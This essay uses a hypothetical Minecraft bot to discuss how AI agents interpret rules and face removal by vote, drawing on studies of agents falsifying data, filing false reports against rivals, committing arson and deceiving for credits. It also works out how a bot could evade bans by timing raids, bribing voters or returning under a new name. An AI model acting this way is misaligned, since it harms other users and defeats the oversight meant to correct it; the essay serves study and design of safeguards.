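The models usually agreed more when He and colleagues told them all to read a rule in the same way, for example narrowly or according to its purpose. Rewriting the rules helped too. A server could replace its ban on moving supplies with "take up to ten logs from an unlocked chest, leave a sign, and replace them within a day". Readers would then have little reason to disagree about the rule, but they could still agree on an outcome the chest's owner hates. Detailed rules also work badly in unforeseen situations, which is presumably why Astral Camp left its list of griefing acts open-ended.

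### Asking, and what to do without an answer

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified when its words and context together don't determine what the person wants done. The agent should then ask or wait instead of picking one reading. The same advice applies to rules, and the best person to ask about the chest is its owner.

The owner may be offline for a week, while the user is there and wants the logs. Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026), in *DRIP-R*, give a reason not to let whoever is present settle the matter. They built 40 shopping disputes around unclear parts of Amazon's real returns policy, such as what counts as "unused". Four models often decided identical cases differently, and two people who judged which outcomes were plausible also disagreed substantially. Simulated customers with extraverted or neurotic personalities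 got better outcomes than agreeable ones, though the rules and purchases were the same. A pushy user could similarly talk a bot into a generous reading of the rule about chests.

If nobody answers, the bot can weigh several readings of the rules by their probability. Taking 64 logs from the chest earns 12 points more than walking to the forest. If breaking the server's rules this way counts as a loss of 50 points, the bot should walk whenever it gives more than $12/50 = 24\%$ probability to readings that forbid taking the logs. Even if it is 70% sure that it may take them, it should leave them. For an errand of only five logs, using the chest saves about nine minutes, or nine points. If breaking the rules over five logs counts as a loss of 20 points, the limit rises to 45%, so the same bot could borrow them and leave a sign.

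A more cautious bot would do only what every reading of the rule permits. It could walk to the forest or wait for the owner. But with enough imagination, someone can find a reading that forbids almost any action. The forest might belong to somebody, for example. A bot that obeyed every such reading could end up standing still, so it has to ignore far-fetched ones, and its designers have to decide how unlikely a reading must be to count as far-fetched.

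### What the players would agree to

Tan Zhi-Xuan, Oldenburg's co-author on the rule-learning experiments, proposed in a 2022 talk that AI systems should follow norms a community sets for their particular role, rather than maximise people's preferences. The proposal draws on contractualism, a philosophical tradition in which rules are justified if the people living under them could agree to them, or at least couldn't reasonably reject them.

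One way to apply this is to ask what would happen if everybody did the same. Besides the owner, the server has nine human players and the bot. If each of them took five logs from the chest, 78 would remain. If each tried to take 64, the second visitor would empty it and the other eight would get nothing. The bot can infer that taking 64 is a bad general policy without an estimate of how much anyone likes logs.

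The economist John Roemer made the idea precise. Let $e_i$ be the amount that player $i$ takes and $V_i$ the resulting value to that player. The amounts form a *Kantian equilibrium* if, for every player and every factor $\alpha \geq 0$,

$$V_i(e_1, \dots, e_N) \geq V_i(\alpha e_1, \dots, \alpha e_N).$$

In a Kantian equilibrium, no player would want everyone to take more, or less, by the same factor. A server where everybody steals can be a Nash equilibrium, but it isn't a Kantian equilibrium if even one player would be better off with everybody stealing half as much.

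The answer depends on how the bot describes its action. Taking five logs each is harmless once, but doing it every day would empty the chest within three days unless the owner refilled it.

Tan distinguishes three levels of compliance. In *mere compliance*, the AI follows the letter of a norm. In *wilful compliance*, it also respects terms everybody takes for granted, such as leaving the owner enough wood to work with. In *enlightened compliance*, it follows the principles behind the norms and helps people revise bad ones, perhaps by suggesting a shared woodpile.

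One reader objected that anything short of enlightened compliance would be awful. The reader argued that an AI that took norms literally would become a rules-lawyer and alienate people, while learning the spirit of the rules would require much the same computations as learning human values, so talking about norms would gain little. Tan agreed that literal readings fail and said the AI should consider several interpretations and allow for unwritten terms, but still expected these terms to be easier to learn than everyone's values. This seems right for a bot that runs errands, since it has to know what visitors owe the owner of a chest but doesn't need to know the owner's goals in life.

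The reader also pointed out that people write rules for other people and rely on human habits and limitations. "Take a few logs if you need them" works because human visitors come rarely and get bored. A bot could visit every chest on the server once an hour and take five logs each time. Tan thought this kind of problem would become serious mainly if AI came to run most of the economy, but on a server with ten players, one bot might be enough to make it serious.

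### Someone to give a ruling

Players who imagine what everybody would agree to can still reach different answers. In an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Gillian Hadfield and her colleagues emphasise that a group needs one shared answer, because its members have to know which behaviour to punish and which to avoid. They call whatever supplies that answer a *classification institution*. In a small band, it may be just talk around the fire. As a group grows and its members become less alike, gaps and disagreements multiply, and people want an identifiable body to resolve them. Its decisions have to be fairly stable, clear and neutral, or people won't coordinate on them.

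Hadfield and her colleagues expect attempts to build a fixed set of values or laws into AI to fail, because communities keep changing their norms. They want agents with normative competence, together with institutions that AI systems can understand and that work at AI's speed and scale. On a Minecraft server, the moderators could serve as that institution. The bot would send them its question about the chest, and they would publish the answer beside the rules for every later visitor, human or not. This avoids the contradictory repairs that Cao found in the airline test. The process is elaborate for a question about five logs, and an owner who disliked the ruling could still buy a lock, but a single ruling would cover every chest on the server.

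### HarvestBench

Good rules are useful only if they affect what the agent does when breaking them would be easier. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested written instructions in a farming game where a language model directs two tractors that bring corn to a barn. The tractors drive themselves, but when an animal blocks the way, the game stops and the model chooses what to do. Driving over the animal uses no extra fuel. Swerving usually uses 2 extra units, though about a fifth of the time it uses none. The model can also leave the pasture, which uses more fuel than swerving. The tractors never ran out of fuel.

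Hitting a rock deducts 10 units, and all nine models avoided at least 99% of the rocks, so they understood the penalties. In one version of the instructions, the crew's score depended on crops, teamwork and "whether you conduct yourself as a moral agent", without defining "moral". The other version left out morality, and neither version mentioned animals.

The nine models made 7,201 decisions. The table shows how often they drove over animals. The third column comes from later runs without a short section on driving controls. The last column gives the average number of crops they took from the five in a neighbour's plot.

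| Model | Morality line | Morality line, no section on controls | No morality line | Neighbour's crops taken, with morality line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 0.9–1.2% | 100.0% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 0.0% | 84.6% | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 1.3% | 100.0% | 3.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 0.9–1.0% | 98.4% | 4.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 2.8–4.8% | 91.0% | 3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.8% | 2.8–3.4% | – | 1.9 |
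| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 3.6–4.2% | 100.0% | 3.7 |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | – | 92.2% | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.2–99.4% | 98.8% | 4.3 |

The morality line made a large difference to the models that reason before they answer, but barely affected Mistral Small and GPT-4o mini, which don't. When Brazilek and colleagues kept the line but switched off Claude Haiku 4.5's reasoning, the model's rate rose from 4.5% to 94.3%. The table has no figure for Sonnet 5 without the line because the model's reasoning was effectively off in that run.

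The section on controls consisted of four bullet points left over from an earlier version of the game. They covered how to move, what fuel was for and the fact that the tractor flattens whatever is in its way, but did not mention animals. Sonnet 5's rate was about 18% with these bullet points and 3% without them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 39% with them and 4% without. In further tests on Gemini, adding back any single bullet had little effect, and so did adding filler text of the same length. Brazilek and colleagues suspect that the full section makes the model reason like a driver following the machine's rules, but their tests don't establish this. A Minecraft bot's instructions are mostly about how to operate the bot, so an instruction to be considerate could have less effect for the same reason.

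Naming what to protect worked much better. When the instructions listed the treatment of animals as part of the score, Sonnet 5's rate fell from 19.0% to 0.6% and Haiku 4.5's from 7.5% to 0.4%. Similarly, in NormGym, GPT-5.6 Sol did about twice as well when it was told the norm. Server owners should therefore write "don't take wood from buildings" as well as "be nice", even though no list will be complete.

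A model can also misread a plain sentence in its own favour. GPT-5.6 Terra drove over only three animals, all boars, and in one case described the boar as "safe to pass per briefing", although the instructions covered only the tractor's safety.

The game's closest equivalent to the neighbour's chest is the neighbour's crops. They stood behind a fence with gaps in it, nearer the barn than most of the crew's own corn, and the list of destinations labelled them as the neighbour's. Every model took some, and the morality line made no significant difference. Brazilek and colleagues think this is because the game stops the tractor and prompts the model to decide what to do about each animal, but never prompts it about the theft. A bot's designers could try adding a similar prompt by having the software pause whenever the bot is about to open another player's chest or break another player's wall,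 and offer it the forest as an alternative.

HarvestBench is weaker evidence about how these models would treat people. The victims are animals, and the neighbour is only a label on some corn, so nobody can complain or vote to remove the driver. All nine models spared farm animals more often than wild ones, perhaps partly because farm animals are worth money. The kill rates therefore don't predict how often a model would damage another player's house. The effects of the wording are more likely to carry over to a Minecraft bot, because it also gets its values and operating instructions in the same prompt.

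### Knowing better

An agent can also break a rule it understands. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models on 40 simulated work tasks in which they could meet a target by breaking an ethical, legal or safety constraint. In one task, a model had to recruit 50 eligible patients for a clinical trial but found only 30. It decided without evidence that the other patients' test results were typing errors, and changed them. Claude Opus 4.7 committed no violations in 80 runs, while Grok 4.20 committed them in 62.8% of its runs. When the researchers asked each model to judge its own conduct, seven of the eleven models with violations rated at least 82% of their own violations as unethical.

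In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which replayed a security test in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 had acted against real people outside the test. The researchers found that the model often acted the same way in the replays, even where it said, when asked directly, that this would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models.

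A moderator who wants to know how a bot treats chests should check the server's log of who opened them, even if the bot can explain the rule perfectly.

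## Removal by vote as a signal and a safeguard

A moderator can ban a bot after seeing in the server's log that it has emptied five chests. On some servers the players vote on bans instead, and the commenter who proposed the Minecraft challenge wanted a useful bot that could avoid being voted out. Removal can work as a training signal, because a removed bot stops earning reward, and as a safeguard, because the bot can't do any more damage, whether or not it has learned anything.

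### When a ban deters

Let $g$ be the extra reward the bot gets by breaking a rule, $p$ the chance that players remove it for doing so, and $V$ the reward it could still earn by staying. The threat of removal deters the bot only if

$$pV > g.$$

Robbing the neighbour's chest earns 63 points and walking to the forest earns 51, so $g$ is 12. Suppose players ban the bot after one raid in twenty, once it has delivered the logs, and never ban it for anything else. For the risk of a ban to deter raiding, staying must be worth more than $12/0.05 = 240$ points to the bot. Whether it is worth that much depends on how many errands the bot has left.

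| Errands left after this one | Value of staying | Average loss from a raid | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 540 | 27.0 | Forest |
| 5 | 285 | 14.3 | Forest |
| 4 | 234 | 11.7 | Chest |
| 1 | 63 | 3.2 | Chest |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Chest |

The values allow for the chance of a ban during later raids. A bot that plans this way leaves the chests alone while it has many errands left, then robs them on its last five. A ban cannot deter the last raid, even if the players are certain to catch the bot, because it has no errands left to lose.

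It helps if the bot can't predict which errand will be its last. If every errand has a 10% chance of being the last, the bot can always expect nine more, worth 459 points. A raid then loses it 23 points on average, so it keeps walking to the forest. If the chance is 25%, it can expect only three more, and it robs chests from the first day.

Training can also make the bot short-sighted. Suppose it acts 20 times a second, and its designers set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0.999 per action. A reward five minutes away then counts for about 0.25% of its full value. The trip to the forest takes longer than that, so losing the next hundred errands would have little effect on training.

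### The wrong lessons

Even if a ban carries a large penalty, the bot can't tell from the ban alone what it did wrong. Suppose it robs chests on half of its errands and, independently, breaks windows on half, and players ban it only for robbing chests. After two bans, there is a one in four chance that it had broken windows both times, in which case a rule against breaking windows would fit the evidence equally well. If the bot has twenty irrelevant habits like this, about five of them will fit. After five bans, fewer than one would fit on average, but at one ban per 40 errands, five bans take about 200 errands. That is easy to run in a simulation, but on a real server, players who have banned a bot twice may not invite it back. A one-line explanation with the first ban would be far more informative, at least to a bot that runs on a language model.

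The bot can also reduce its risk of a ban without behaving any better. If robbing chests only while their owners are offline cuts that risk from 5% to 1%, staying has to be worth 1,200 points before the threat of a ban deters it.

Where players vote on removal, the bot can avoid it by winning over enough voters. If removal takes five of the ten players' votes, the bot is safe as long as six players are happy with it. It could take all 128 logs from the neighbour's chest, deliver 64 to the user and share the rest among five other players, and the neighbour's one vote would not be enough to remove it.

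Adding a penalty for removal on top of the lost reward can make doing nothing the bot's best option. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 points and even a polite errand carries a 6% risk of removal. Each errand then earns 51 points but loses an average of 60 to the penalty, so the bot is better off standing still, as the penalised learners in NormGym often did.

If players remove the bot, designers could credit it with the reward it would have expected from staying, which would cancel these incentives. Removal would then be a better safeguard, because the bot would gain nothing by hiding its raids, giving presents to voters or coming back under a new name. But the threat of removal would no longer deter it from robbing the chest, so it would have to learn to leave the chest alone from other feedback.

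### Voting people out

Economists have tested removal by vote on people. In *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005) gave 16 students ten experimental dollars each in each of 15 rounds. The students could keep the money or put any amount of it in a group account. Every dollar in the account paid 20 cents to each member, so contributing a dollar earned the group $3.20 but cost the contributor 80 cents. If everybody contributed everything, each student would earn $32 a round, compared with $10 if nobody contributed.

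Without voting, average contributions fell from 67% of the students' money in the first round to 8% in the last. The same students then played a version in which they could vote to remove one another after every round except the last. Anyone who received votes from at least half of the group moved to a second group for the rest of the game, with five dollars a round and no voting. Contributions started at 83% and reached 98% by round 12.

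The voters expelled only the lowest contributor or the two lowest together. They expelled few people, an average of 1.25 to 4.5 per game, depending on the group's experience. Everyone could see how many votes each player had received, so a few votes served as a warning, and players who received them usually contributed more in the next round. Average earnings rose even when Cinyabuguma and colleagues included the expelled players, who earned much less than the rest.

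In the last round, with no vote to follow, contributions fell sharply. The inequality for the bot predicts this. In a group where everybody contributes everything, a player gains 8 dollars by keeping their ten dollars but, if expelled, loses about 27 dollars for each round spent in the second group. When ten rounds remain after the current one, a 3% chance of expulsion is enough to deter a selfish player. When one remains, it takes about 30%, and in the last round expulsion is no longer possible. Cinyabuguma and colleagues suspect that the groups relied so heavily on the threat of expulsion that their members never learned to trust one another.

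Later experiments fit this pattern. *Ostracism and the provision of a public good* (Maier-Rigaud, Martinsson and Staffiero, 2010) found that the option to exclude members raised contributions except in the first and last rounds. In *Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment*, players could vote one another out only once, after round 5 of 15. Adding a vote on punishment after round 10 raised contributions in the rounds leading up to that vote.

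These voters had much better information than players on a server. They saw exactly what everyone had contributed, and they knew one another only by randomly assigned letters, so they had little else to judge. Each selfish choice also hurt all the other members equally, whereas a theft from a chest hurts one person and the others may never hear about it.

### Who bans whom on real servers

Most Minecraft servers don't start out with votes. Enfascination's *Bringing big data to the science of community* describes Seth Frey's five-year study of how these servers govern themselves. His program checked servers every couple of hours for two years, and the results cover more than 150,000 communities. Each began with one administrator and no rules. The administrator could then install software for things like private property, trade or letting players monitor one another. Frey counted a server as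 successful if it built up a core of players who came back at least weekly for a month, and by his count about 19 out of 20 failed.

Large communities did best when they dealt with the full range of problems that come with shared resources and gave the administrator more power. Among communities with about four regular players, no style of government was clearly better than any other. A ten-player server is much closer in size to the small communities, so a vote may work about as well there as a single moderator. But Frey observed these servers without assigning their rules at random, so successful servers may have attracted stronger administrators rather than succeeded because of them.

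The typical server lasted nine weeks. A bot that has learned this loses less from a ban than one that predicts it will stay for years, and in the eighth week it may lose almost nothing.

*Breaking the Building Blocks of Hate*, by Kowert, Botelho and Newhouse, looked more closely at bans on three Minecraft servers in early 2022. It was written for the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism and other hatred. The records covered 458 moderator actions against 374 players, and 94% of the reports came from the largest server. Temporary bans made up 46% of the actions, permanent bans 20% and verbal warnings 19%. Cheating with modified software was the most common offence, at 40% of reports, followed by harassment at 16%.

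Only 21 of the 90 permanently banned players had an earlier sanction on record. The other 69 may have done something much worse, or been warned before the records began. But these moderators often didn't give the series of public warnings that worked well in the expulsion experiment.

Temporary bans seemed to improve the behavior of the players who received them. Their hateful messages fell by 93%, severely toxic ones by 85% and sexually explicit ones by 82%. However, Kowert and colleagues could match only 48 incidents of any kind to the chat. Moderators also tend to step in when a player is at their worst, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. More frequent moderation had no measurable effect on the server as a whole.

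The server with the least harmful chat had the most detailed rules and one moderator for every 41 players, compared with about one for every 500 on the others. It was also the smallest and had older players, and three servers aren't enough to show which of these differences mattered. The study covers mostly what people wrote, with little about griefing.

A temporary ban gives a person time to calm down and think about why they were banned. A bot that comes back with the same policy and no memory of the ban will do the same things again. Banning a bot temporarily is useful mainly because it gives the owner time to fix something.

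### Agents that file false reports

The threat of removal can itself become a weapon. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, let AI agents report one another for breaking written rules. An agent that the system removed earned nothing from then on. They built three environments, each lasting up to 15 rounds:

- In the marketing environment, agents advertise products on a social network and compete for votes from 64 simulated users.
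- In the chatbot environment, two agents answer the same request and five simulated users choose the better answer.
- In the fishing environment, agents share a lake, and if they catch too many fish the stock collapses for everyone.

Half of the agents in each run were misaligned. In the main version, Ye and Steinhardt trained them on bad advice and insecure computer code, unrelated to advertising, chatbots or fish. The compliant agents had the same amount of training on good advice and secure code. In other versions, the misaligned agents had instructions to win at all costs, and the most explicit instructions included using reports to get rid of competitors.

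At first, any report removed its target immediately. The misaligned agents broke the rules more often, and in the marketing and chatbot environments they also filed many false reports. In both environments, compliant agents were removed nearly as fast as violators. Nobody had trained the agents to file false reports. One wrote that it would report a direct competitor because "it's always good to eliminate competition".

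In the fishing environment, the same kind of agent reported mostly real violations, because a fisher benefits most from removing whoever is emptying the lake, while an advertiser benefits from removing any rival. The accuracy of the reports therefore depended on what the reporters stood to gain. When told to win at all costs, even the fishers filed so many false reports that most agents were removed within three rounds.

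Ye and Steinhardt compared five ways of handling reports. Each score below compares the share of violators removed with the share of compliant agents removed, and random removal would score 1. The first three columns of scores are for the agents trained on bad advice and insecure code. The last column gives each method's lowest score across all 12 combinations of environment and type of bad agent.

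| Method | What a report does | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing | Lowest of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Removes the target | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Checked | Removes the target if a small AI model confirms the violation | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | Same as Checked, but a rejected report removes the reporter | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| RepVote | Leads to a check only if the reporters' reputations add up to enough | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
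| EscRepVote | Same as RepVote, but each further false report costs more reputation | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

Backfire did best against agents explicitly told to abuse reports, because they kept filing false ones and getting removed. It did worse than chance in the chatbot environment, where it also removed compliant agents for honest mistakes and for errors by the checking model. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations, so it is the safest choice for designers who don't know what kind of bad agent to expect. It needed less checking than Checked in eight of them.

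RepVote and EscRepVote both give each agent a reputation between 0 and 1. After $v$ valid reports and $f$ false ones, an agent's reputation under RepVote is

$$\rho = \frac{2 + v}{3 + v + f}.$$

EscRepVote replaces $f$ with a penalty that grows with each false report:

$$\rho = \frac{2 + v}{3 + v + k(1 + 2 + \dots + f)}, \qquad k = 3.$$

Every agent starts at 2/3. An agent that files only false reports loses its reputation as follows:

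| False reports | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The system checks a target once the reputations of the agents who reported it add up to 2/3. One report from a newcomer is therefore enough, but it takes two reports from agents with a reputation of 0.33, or four from agents with a reputation of 0.17.

The growing penalty is meant to stop agents from building up trust with true reports and then using it to get away with false ones. Under RepVote, an agent that files 100 reports can make 33 of them false without falling below its starting reputation. Under EscRepVote, it can make only five false.

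The same penalty is hard on honest reporters who file many reports. After 100 reports, someone who is right 90% of the time has a reputation of 0.89 under RepVote but only 0.36 under EscRepVote. If they keep reporting with the same accuracy, their EscRepVote reputation eventually falls towards zero. On a small server, the player who reports the most may well be the most conscientious, so a designer might want old mistakes to expire.

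The experiments had written rules and a clear split between good and bad agents, and the only penalty was removal. The bad agents didn't try to trick the checking model, though real ones might. Another AI model decided which reports counted as false. It agreed with a stronger judge on 81–89% of agents and missed violations more often than it flagged ones that hadn't happened, so some of the "false" reports may have been true. None of the methods can act on a theft that nobody reports.

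A Minecraft server could avoid some of these problems by checking reports against its log. But its players also have rivalries, and a bot makes an easy target. The bot may be able to file reports too, and if it competes with other bots for errands, it has the same reason to lie as the advertisers did.

### Laws, votes and arson

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents laws and votes and left them alone for 15 days. Each of five simulated towns had ten agents with the same roles, tools and rules, which prohibited theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. Agents needed credits to recharge their energy and died if it ran out. They could propose almost anything at the town hall, including deleting another agent, and a proposal passed if 70% of the agents voted for it.

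Four of the towns each ran on a single model, and the fifth ran on a mixture of models. The crime totals come from Emergence AI's announcement, *EMERGENCE WORLD*.

| Town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 |

The power to remove agents by vote did little in the Gemini town because nobody used it. Seven votes could have deleted any arsonist, but all ten agents were still there after 683 crimes. The GPT-5-mini agents committed hardly any crimes, but they also didn't do what they needed to survive, and all of them died within a week. A low crime count alone therefore doesn't show that agents are behaving well.

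In the mixed town, two Gemini agents called Flora and Mira committed 216 of the 237 crimes in the paper's breakdown by agent, including 53 acts of arson. The company's total is higher than 237. Kade, an agent running on Claude, had committed no crimes in the all-Claude town. After Flora burned down Kade's home and the library twice, Kade threatened Flora and stole from it twice. Agents running on Grok committed violations in 4.6% of their actions when they were among themselves, but in only 0.4% in the mixed town.

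Emergence AI also describes how Mira cast the decisive vote for its own deletion. In its diary, Mira called this "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". Without that vote, the proposal would have fallen short of the 70% threshold. A high threshold protects innocent agents from a small hostile group, but it can also keep in place an agent that most of the others want to remove.

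The agents tried to influence votes but rarely succeeded. In the Grok town they made about 25 explicit offers to buy votes. Across all five towns, Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two completed deals, and in one of them the recipient returned the money. Still, these attempts make it realistic to worry that a bot would hand out stolen logs before a vote.

The crime count also did not include dishonesty. The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed deception, with 18 cases. In nearly all of them, an agent begged for credits while it still had some. To find such cases, Akkil and colleagues had an AI model read every action, then checked its labels against the town's records. The model had labelled some true complaints about theft and arson as lies. A server that uses an AI model to judge reports could therefore punish players for telling the truth, unless it also checks the log.

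The simulation is weak evidence about how likely agents are to commit crimes. The results come from one representative run per town, using cheap models that are now out of date. The instructions also encouraged violence. They called it criminal but listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to gain influence, and they told one agent to create conflict through "physical confrontations". Akkil and colleagues make no causal claims about the models.

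### What a vote measures

A vote to remove a bot from a Minecraft server could reflect the harm the bot has done, how annoying it is, or what players think of bots in general.

As with pooled comparisons, the result of a vote depends much more on how many players object to the bot than on how badly it has harmed any of them. If the bot robs the same neighbour every day, only that neighbour has a reason to vote against it, and one vote in ten won't remove it. But a bot that damages nothing may be voted out within an hour for greeting everybody in the chat every thirty seconds.

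Prejudice against bots also weakens deterrence. If players sometimes ban a bot that has done nothing wrong, only the extra risk from breaking a rule can deter it:

$$(p_{\text{break}} - p_{\text{behave}})\,V > g.$$

Suppose players ban the bot after 20% of the errands on which it behaves and 22% of those on which it robs a chest. It can expect about five more errands, worth 255 points in total, so the extra 2 percentage points of risk lower its expected score by about 5 points, while the robbery adds 12. If players never banned it when it behaved, a 2% chance of a ban for robbing would be enough to deter it whenever it had at least about a dozen errands ahead. Players who ban bots regardless of how they behave therefore give them less reason to behave.

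Players can have legitimate reasons to dislike bots, so designers shouldn't always treat that dislike as a prejudice to correct for. Some players may want a server where everything was built by hand, and Astral Camp already bans software that plays the game for someone. Players are entitled to remove even a polite bot for that reason, but it would be a mistake to train the bot on the removal as if it had done something wrong.

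It would therefore make sense to ask players separately whether they want a bot on the server at all and whether it has harmed them. They could decide the first question by vote. If they vote to have a bot, a complaint from one player whose chest is empty should be enough to suspend it while a moderator checks the server log, even if the other nine players are happy with the wood it gave them.
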